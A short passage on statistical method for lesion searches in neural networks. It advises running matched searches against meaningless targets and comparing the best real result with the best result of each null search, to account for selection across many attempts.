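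It also helps to repeat the whole search with a meaningless target, using the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule. For example, the experimenter could shuffle the diagnoses in the classifier's training data, or look for a lesion that spares words with an even number of letters and harms the rest. If the search reaches the meaningless target about as often as the real one, its success rate is little evidence of how the network organises language. For a p-value, the experimenter should compare the best real result with the best result from each of many such searches, not with single random lesions, because the real result was selected from many attempts.
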